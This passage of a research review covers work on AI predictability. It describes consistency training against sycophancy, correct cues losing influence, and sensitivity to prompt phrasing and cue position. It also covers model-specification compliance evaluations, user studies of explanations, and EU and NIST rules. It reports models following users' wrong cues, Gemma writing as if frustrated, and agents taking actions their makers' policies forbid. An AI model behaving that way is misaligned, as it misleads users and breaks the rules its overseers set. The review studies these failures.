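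Sycophancy was measured as how much more often a model gave the cued answer when the cue was present, divided by the same increase in the untrained model. A ratio of 1 means that training did not change the cue's effect, and 0 means that training eliminated it. On unseen questions, averaged over five models, AttCT reached 0.019 and MLPCT 0.19, both much better than BCT. On MMLU, ACT was best at 0.03.

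BCT did better on a problem that develops over a conversation. When a user rejects every answer, Gemma models start to write as if they were distressed. Gemma 3 27B's frustration, rated by another model on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged 4.5 over 20 turns. BCT training on such conversations lowered the average to 0.5, but the three methods that match internal states made the problem worse. Gautam and colleagues suggest this is because the frustration appears in the model's responses, while these methods match internal states only on the text that the two prompts share. Training against one problem can also worsen another. After MLPCT training against sycophancy, the frustration score rose to 5.9.

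### Correct cues lost as much influence as wrong ones

All these sycophancy tests used cues that named a wrong answer, so ignoring the cue was always right. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) also tested cues that named the correct answer. It compared BCT, ACT, AttCT and a fourth method, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), on the same data. RMCT collects many answers to each prompt and uses rewards to make the cued answer equally common with and without the cue. If the cue named B, and a model chose B in 60% of its answers with the cue and 20% without it, each B would get a reward of −0.16 and every other answer would get +0.24.

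Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods reduced the harm from wrong cues. Before training, a wrong cue of this type made Gemma switch to the cued answer on 49% of the test questions it answered correctly without a cue. Training cut this to between 9% and 26%, depending on the method. For Llama, the rate fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%.

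The effect was weaker on new types of cue, such as a worked example with a false answer. BCT left Llama's average rate for these at 42%. AttCT's near-zero ratio in the June paper doesn't contradict this, because that test paired unseen questions with cue wordings from the training data.

Consistency may not explain all of BCT's effect. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on the same answers without any cues and got two thirds of BCT's reduction in cue-following. The same control made Llama follow cues more often.

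The next table covers questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. It shows how often the model followed a cue to the correct answer and how often it followed a cue to a different wrong answer.

| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
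| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Consistency training made correct cues lose about as much influence as wrong ones. When Gemma would otherwise have answered a question wrongly, a user who suggested the right answer could correct it about 62% of the time before BCT, but only 6% of the time afterwards. Gupta and colleagues had predicted in writing that correct cues would lose influence, and this happened in every training run. They chose the comparison between 62% and 6% later, so those exact figures are less secure than the general result.

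### Why the training has this effect

The result follows from how the methods choose their targets. The target is what the model does without the cue, so it can't depend on whether the cue is right.

| Answer without the cue | Cue | BCT's target | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | C | Protects a correct answer |
| C | C | C | None |
| B | C | B | Discourages a useful correction |
| B | A | B | Keeps one wrong answer instead of another |

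BCT improves the model in the first case and harms it in the third. Of the 1,213 training cues, 239 named the correct answer. For 144 of these cues with Gemma and 114 with Llama, the training target was a different answer, so training penalised the model for accepting a valid correction. The other three methods have no better source of targets, and under all four, a model would minimise its training error by ignoring the cue entirely.

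How much weight a cue deserves depends on how often its source is right. Suppose a model gives four options the probabilities A 10%, B 30%, C 50% and D 10%, and a user suggests B. If *r* is the chance that such a user is right, and wrong suggestions are spread evenly over the three incorrect options, Bayes' rule multiplies B's probability by *r* and each of the others by (1 − *r*)/3, then rescales the results to total 100%. For a user who is right 80% of the time, B rises from 30% to 84%. For a user who is only guessing, *r* is 25% and B stays at 30%. Consistency training teaches the model to ignore the suggestion, which amounts to assuming that every user is guessing. That assumption suited the training data, in which the cue was right about 20% of the time, but it would be wrong for an expert.

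Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this with two new kinds of target for BCT. One applied Bayes' rule with *r* set to a fixed value, such as 80%. The other used the answer key. It kept the model's own answer if it was right, replaced a wrong answer if the cue was right, and dropped all other cases. Gupta and colleagues counted a model as selective if correct cues lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones, and neither kind of target achieved this. On Gemma, correct cues lost 1.26 times as much influence as wrong ones with ordinary BCT, 1.45 times as much with the Bayes' rule targets (with *r* at 80%), and 1.06 times as much with the answer-key targets. Both changes mostly weakened the training's effect on all cues.

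Gemma may have had little selectivity for training to preserve. On questions it couldn't answer alone, the untrained model followed correct cues 61% to 66% of the time and wrong ones 56% to 59%. A model that can barely tell good suggestions from bad can do little except give all of them more or less weight. Larger models might be able to learn the difference, but Gupta and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna, who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with a target equivalent to BCT's. They found that training made the models agree less with users who suggested the correct answer.

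Rewarding correct answers looks more promising than rewarding consistency. Qian Wang and colleagues trained models this way, using cues that were right half the time, and Gupta and colleagues report that those models kept their performance when the cue was right. Unlike consistency training, this approach needs questions with known answers.

### Cues in a new position

Gupta and colleagues also moved the cue to other places in the prompt. The table shows how much of Llama's tendency to follow wrong cues each method removed. Negative figures mean the trained model followed wrong cues more often than the untrained one.

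| Method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

After ACT, a wrong cue before the question changed only about 3% of Llama's correct answers, but the same cue at the end of the prompt changed about 59%. A user who knew that developers had trained the model to ignore opinions, and who had checked this by putting the opinion before the question, would badly mispredict how the model responds when the opinion comes at the end.

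The difference remains after accounting for the stronger effect that cues near the end have on untrained models. When Gupta and colleagues compared only cues that untrained Llama followed about equally often, ACT still removed 82% of the effect of cues placed before the options and 17% of the effect of cues placed after them. A likely explanation is that these models process text from left to right. A cue at the start can affect how the model processes everything that follows, and the training corrected that effect. When the cue comes last, the model has already processed the question and the options.

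RMCT depended least on cue position in Llama. In Gemma, it removed only 10% of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt, under a stricter count that allowed for the model's tendency to answer D. Gemma had come to choose D for 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that often answers D regardless of the cue appears to resist every cue that names another letter. Without the stricter count, RMCT therefore seemed to do fairly well in Gemma too.

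Spreading the training cues over all four positions helped. BCT then removed 93% of the cues' effect at the end of the prompt for Gemma and 55% for Llama, but the share it removed at the original position for Llama fell from 72% to 38%. Correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones.

### The same attention heads carry the remaining errors

A network's attention patterns come from many separate units called attention heads. Gupta and colleagues had previously identified a few heads that carry cues to the answer in these models. Some pick up the cued letter, and others pass on its influence. If consistency training had removed this mechanism, any remaining errors would have to arise in some other way.

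Gupta and colleagues tested this by replacing those heads' activations with the ones from the uncued prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with 65% and 82% in the two untrained models. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training therefore weakened the mechanism's effect on the answer without removing it.

For ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in the layers before these heads. When Gupta and colleagues copied the trained attention weights from one block of those layers into the untrained model, it showed about half to three quarters of the improvement. The layers after the heads contributed at most 8%. ACT and AttCT may therefore work partly by reducing how much of the cue reaches the heads.

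A mechanism that is still in place might become active again after further training. To test this, Gupta and colleagues briefly trained the models on unrelated, harmless instructions. The rate at which the ACT-trained Llama followed wrong cues then rose from 24% to 43%. But the original Llama's rate also rose, from 56% to 70%, so much of the increase seems to be a general effect of the extra training.

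### Training on many phrasings

Rewording a question is a simpler case than adding an opinion, because the correct answer stays the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared ways of making models less sensitive to phrasing. The experiments used four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, 48 training datasets with several human-written phrasings each, and 11 test datasets with new tasks.

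The simplest method, mixing all the phrasings into the training data, gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but did not make answers more stable across phrasings. Sadrieh found a possible reason in the training steps. Each phrasing produces a slightly different adjustment to the model's parameters, and for 57% of the parameters in the smallest Llama model, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their size.

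Sadrieh's main remedy, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest fifth of each phrasing's adjustments. For each parameter, it then averages only the positive or only the negative adjustments, whichever have the larger total size. If three phrasings produce adjustments of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5, the ordinary average is +0.1, but Prompt-TIES uses +0.4. On the two small models, this roughly halved how much the score on a single question varied between phrasings. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters, it had no such advantage.

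A method closer to consistency training adds a penalty when the model's outputs differ between phrasings. On the larger Llama model it was the best method by every measure, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single phrasing. In the Llama models, the penalty made outputs more consistent across phrasings on the training tasks but not on new tasks.

Sensitivity to phrasing remained large in every case. Depending on the model, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was 34% to 57% of average performance. Users can't avoid the problem by finding one good phrasing, because more than half of the variation on individual questions came from particular combinations of question and phrasing. Stable answers could also be wrong. Sadrieh examined six difficult examples from a model trained with Prompt-TIES. The model gave the same answer to every phrasing in four of them, but in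 one of those four the answer was wrong.

### Who decides what should not matter?

Consistency training requires someone to decide in advance which changes to a prompt should not affect the answer. Sadrieh did this by hand, removing phrasings that changed the task or left out information needed to answer. This is manageable for rewordings of known tasks, but opinions are harder to sort. A user saying "I think the answer is B" should not change the model's answer to 2 + 2. But when a mechanic who has listened to an engine says "I think it's the alternator", the remark is evidence that the model can't get any other way. If someone asking for a restaurant mentions that they like Thai food, the answer should depend on that preference.

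*Position* has a separate category for changes that should alter the output. The condition is

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

where *g* is the change to the input and *g*′ is the matching change to the output. For example, if a model learns a new fact, its answers to questions that depend on that fact should change too. The formula doesn't determine which category a user's remark belongs to. Before training, a developer has to decide whether it is an irrelevant opinion or new information, and the same sentence can be either, depending on who writes it and what they know.

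If every cue in a test suggests a wrong answer, a model that ignores everything users believe will get a perfect score, so the test can't show whether the model ignores too much. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing both correct and wrong cues on the same questions, and placing cues in positions that weren't used in training.

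## When does predictability justify trust?

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. For example, someone may trust a model more after hearing that developers trained it to ignore users' opinions, even though such training often fails when the opinion comes at the end of the prompt. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes how trust and trustworthiness should be connected.

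### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and colleagues say that a person trusts a system if she believes it will do what it should and accepts the risk that it won't. A loan officer who relies on a credit score takes such a risk, because an applicant with a good score may still default. They call what the system should do a contract, whether or not it is written down. "Label these scans correctly" is one contract, and "do not discriminate by race" is another. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfill it, so the same model can be trustworthy under one contract but not another.

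Predictability can make a system trustworthy when its accuracy alone would not. In one of the paper's examples, a credit model is no better than chance overall, but an explanation shows that it does better for some groups of applicants, so a lender can rely on it for those groups.

In this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by changing the system's ability to keep the contract and seeing whether people's trust changes too. Suppose users follow a model's advice 80% of the time, and researchers then secretly cut its accuracy from 90% to 60%. If users still follow the advice 80% of the time, something else, such as a polished interface, caused their trust. That trust was unwarranted even before the change, when the model was 90% accurate.

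Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its behaviour. A person gains trust from the reasoning only if she understands how the system actually reached its output and that process matches her idea of good reasoning. A layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree for choosing a cancer drug and still not know whether the steps are sensible. Trust from behaviour rests on track records, tests and experts' opinions, and is warranted only to the extent that the tested cases resemble the ones the user will face.

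### Published specifications as contracts

Some developers publish specifications, documents that describe how their models should behave. These come close to written contracts. If a model followed its specification, anyone could predict much of its behaviour by reading that document, without knowing how the model works.

Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI tested the company's models against its own specification in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 clauses. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, no matter what, and a user asks for three to choose from. Replying with three breaks the specification, because developers' instructions outrank users'. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The most recent model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87%, but its difference from GPT-5 Thinking is small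 enough that it could be due to chance.

GPT-5 Thinking also graded all the responses, including its own, which is a reason for some caution about its top score. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the figures don't weight the clauses by importance or by how often each situation arises. The conversations are also simple and everyday, with no attempt to trick the model. A failure rate of 13% on such prompts suggests the specification is a useful guide to what these models usually do, but doesn't guarantee how they will behave.

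*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025), an audit from outside the companies, covered 16 models and 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It proposed as a minimum standard that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own document when another copy of that model is the judge. Anthropic's model did so on 82% of prompts, OpenAI's on 76% and Google's on 64%. Google's document dates from 2022, well before the models, so its lower score may partly reflect that nobody was still trying to follow the document. The auditors chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad responses, so the figures don't estimate how often models break their specifications in ordinary use.

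Some of the failures came from the wording of the documents. Under OpenAI's specification, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR would prevent the harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame the clause rather than the models. Someone who reads a clause like this also can't predict whether a model will give the instructions.

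Model specifications leave many conflicts between values unresolved. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes scenarios that force a model to trade one value against another, such as social equity against business effectiveness. Twelve leading models from four companies often responded differently to these scenarios. Some divergence is expected between companies with different specifications, but where a specification doesn't address a conflict, users can't consult it to find out how the model should respond.

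Agents can depart much further from their makers' rules. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) tested 16 models in scenarios that their makers' usage policies partly prohibit. Every model took some forbidden actions. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 2% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79%, and nine models did so in most runs. However, usage policies mainly bind customers, and a company that forbids customers to do something has not necessarily promised that its model will refuse to help. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and how they check this. Users would then at least know how often the models depart from those specifications.

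### Do readable models help people decide?

People may not use a system well even when they can predict it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

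About a fifth of the 1,250 participants in the first experiment had no model. The others guessed what their model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, because on average it was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions.

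The last apartment tested whether people would notice a large mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than those who didn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The problem therefore seems to be one of attention, which designers can address.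 However, the evidence on large mistakes comes from just two unusual apartments, and the participants were not property experts.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept an AI system's advice. They had noticed that in earlier studies the AI was usually far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would look helpful. In one such study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI were right 75% of the time, and the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

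The new experiments therefore used AI systems about as accurate as people. The team recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. Some participants saw its recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument for the LSAT questions.

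On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommendation. Adding explanations to the AI's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer led people to accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so these explanations increased trust without making it more warranted.

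Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did about 5% better with the explanation than without it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task for themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

The team also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. People who doubted the AI still had to work out the right answer.

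### Explanations that people can check

Explanations written by language models did better in at least one recent experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used LSAT questions and compared four kinds of support.

| Shown to participants | Agreed with correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
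| Probabilities for the answers | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. Only the participants who read a language model's explanations did better than the AI would have done alone. This is good evidence that explanations can help people both rely more on right advice and reject wrong advice. Even so, these participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

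*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, in which people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Some had only the full document, some had a tool that retrieved relevant passages, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and were about as accurate. People with the explanations were also fast, but they relied too much on the AI and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

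One plausible reason for the difference is that readers could check the explanations only in the LSAT task. An LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. In the document task, the explanation replaced the evidence. An explanation that readers can't check may simply make them more confident, as happened with Hong and Roth's participants, whose confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

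### Explanations with the wrong content

Replacing an explanation with an irrelevant one tests whether its content matters. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness* with short texts in which a language model describes SHAP scores. They conclude that such narratives work as "trust heuristics" and do not help with decisions. Their evaluators were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instead of people, so the results are only indirect evidence about how people would react.

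The narratives were about a model that predicted a French household's weekly electricity use. In one of five experiments, the evaluators estimated how large the model's error was for each of 60 weeks. They saw that week's narrative, one from a different week, or none.

| Narrative | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
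| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Lukassen and colleagues infer that the mere presence of text raised the evaluators' confidence, but the evidence is weak. Confidence rose by only about 0.1 points, and the rise with the mismatched narratives narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In another experiment, the evaluators predicted whether altering an important feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it about the same. They were right 53% of the time with SHAP scores alone and 58% with a narrative added, a difference that could also be due to chance.

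The clearest result came from corrupted data. The researchers changed the household's recent consumption data to be too low in cold months and too high in warm ones, then asked the evaluators whether each prediction was reliable. The evaluators recognised 30% of the bad predictions without a narrative, but only 15% with one. The narratives had described the corrupted figures accurately, as if nothing were wrong with them. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still hide that the model's data is bad.

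### Is tested accuracy enough?

If explanations often fail to improve decisions, it may be better to test systems thoroughly and worry less about explaining them. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) defends this position for medicine. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, as they did for many years with aspirin and lithium, two of London's examples recounted in *The Deception of Certainty*. Other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but did not work. Doctors' own judgements can also be opaque to everyone else. London concludes that carefully testing whether an intervention helps patients should come before explaining it.

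The main reply is Weld and Bansal's point that tests can have the wrong objective or go out of date. London could answer their pneumonia example, since he asks for evidence of practical benefit, not just accuracy on old records. A trial in which hospitals used the model to decide which patients to send home would probably have exposed its error about asthma, but only by harming patients. Reading the model could expose the error beforehand.

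London's position is harder to defend when conditions change. Suppose a model is right about 95% of patients with common conditions and 60% of patients with a rare one. If 2% of the patients in a trial have the rare condition, the model's accuracy is 94.3%. At a specialist hospital where 30% have it, accuracy falls to 84.5%, although the model has not changed. To foresee this drop, someone would need to know how the model responds to the rare condition, not just the trial result. Weld and Bansal add that using a system can itself change the conditions, as when spammers adapt to a filter.

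Ruling out rare failures also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases without a failure, because 0.999^3000 is about 5%. They have to repeat the tests whenever the system or its users change substantially.

A model can have a flawed objective even if its trial goes perfectly. For example, a trial that measures only deaths will not show that a model keeps patients alive by recommending painful treatment that many of them don't need. Testers can measure more outcomes, but they have to think of them first, and reading the model is one way to find them.

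None of this shows that an explanation helps the doctor at the bedside. The experiments on apartments and reviews suggest that busy users often won't spot a mistake even when they can see how the model works. Intelligibility probably does more good earlier, when developers or auditors have time to study a model and repair it. In Jacovi and colleagues' account, an expert's examination of a system can warrant ordinary users' trust in it.

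Some critics of London's view appeal to fairness instead of safety. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. A patient who doesn't get a transplant may have a claim to know why, even if the decision was accurate, and no test result can satisfy that claim. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable nor a trend towards one.

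### Predictable and harmful

A system can be predictable and still do harm. Suppose a hiring program subtracts ten points for every year an applicant spent out of work caring for a child. Anyone who reads the rule can predict its effect exactly. The rule may do just what the employer wanted, but many people would call it unfair to those applicants.

Different people can have different contracts with the same system. The program keeps the employer's contract, "rank applicants by these rules", but breaks the applicants', "judge me on whether I can do the job". Because it breaks their contract predictably, the applicants have good reason to distrust it. Warranted distrust is useful to someone who can apply elsewhere, challenge the decision or get the rule changed, but does little for someone who has no alternative. A system may also serve its user reliably while harming others, as a model would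 if it always helped with fraud.

Predictability justifies trust only when people have reason to want the behaviour they can predict. European law reflects this in its ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their social behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages. Publishing the scoring formula would make such a system more predictable but not legal.

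### What law and standards ask for

The ban is part of the European Union's AI Act, which also sets requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. Three articles bear most directly on intelligibility and robustness:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for professional users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations.
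- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stop it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with consistent performance throughout the system's life. The security measures must address adversarial examples where relevant.

These three articles don't apply yet. Their requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the new regulation does not change the obligations for the eight categories of stand-alone systems.

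| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including social scoring | February 2025 |
| Article 50, on telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| Articles 13 to 15, for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 to 15, for AI built into regulated products | August 2028 |

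In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly provided more time.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthiness. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances. The framework distinguishes transparency (what happened in a system) from explainability (how it reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user).

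Neither the three articles nor the framework sets a test of whether people can predict how changing an input would affect the output. Even if a provider supplied accuracy figures and clearly explained what an output means, users might still not know what would have changed it.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the researchers who measured agents' reliability, recommends making NIST's draft guidance on evaluating language models more specific. It asks for repeated runs, reworded inputs and reports of the worst outcomes as well as the average. It also asks evaluators to state whether a person will check the system's work. The comment argues that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone who reviews its output, but not to act alone.
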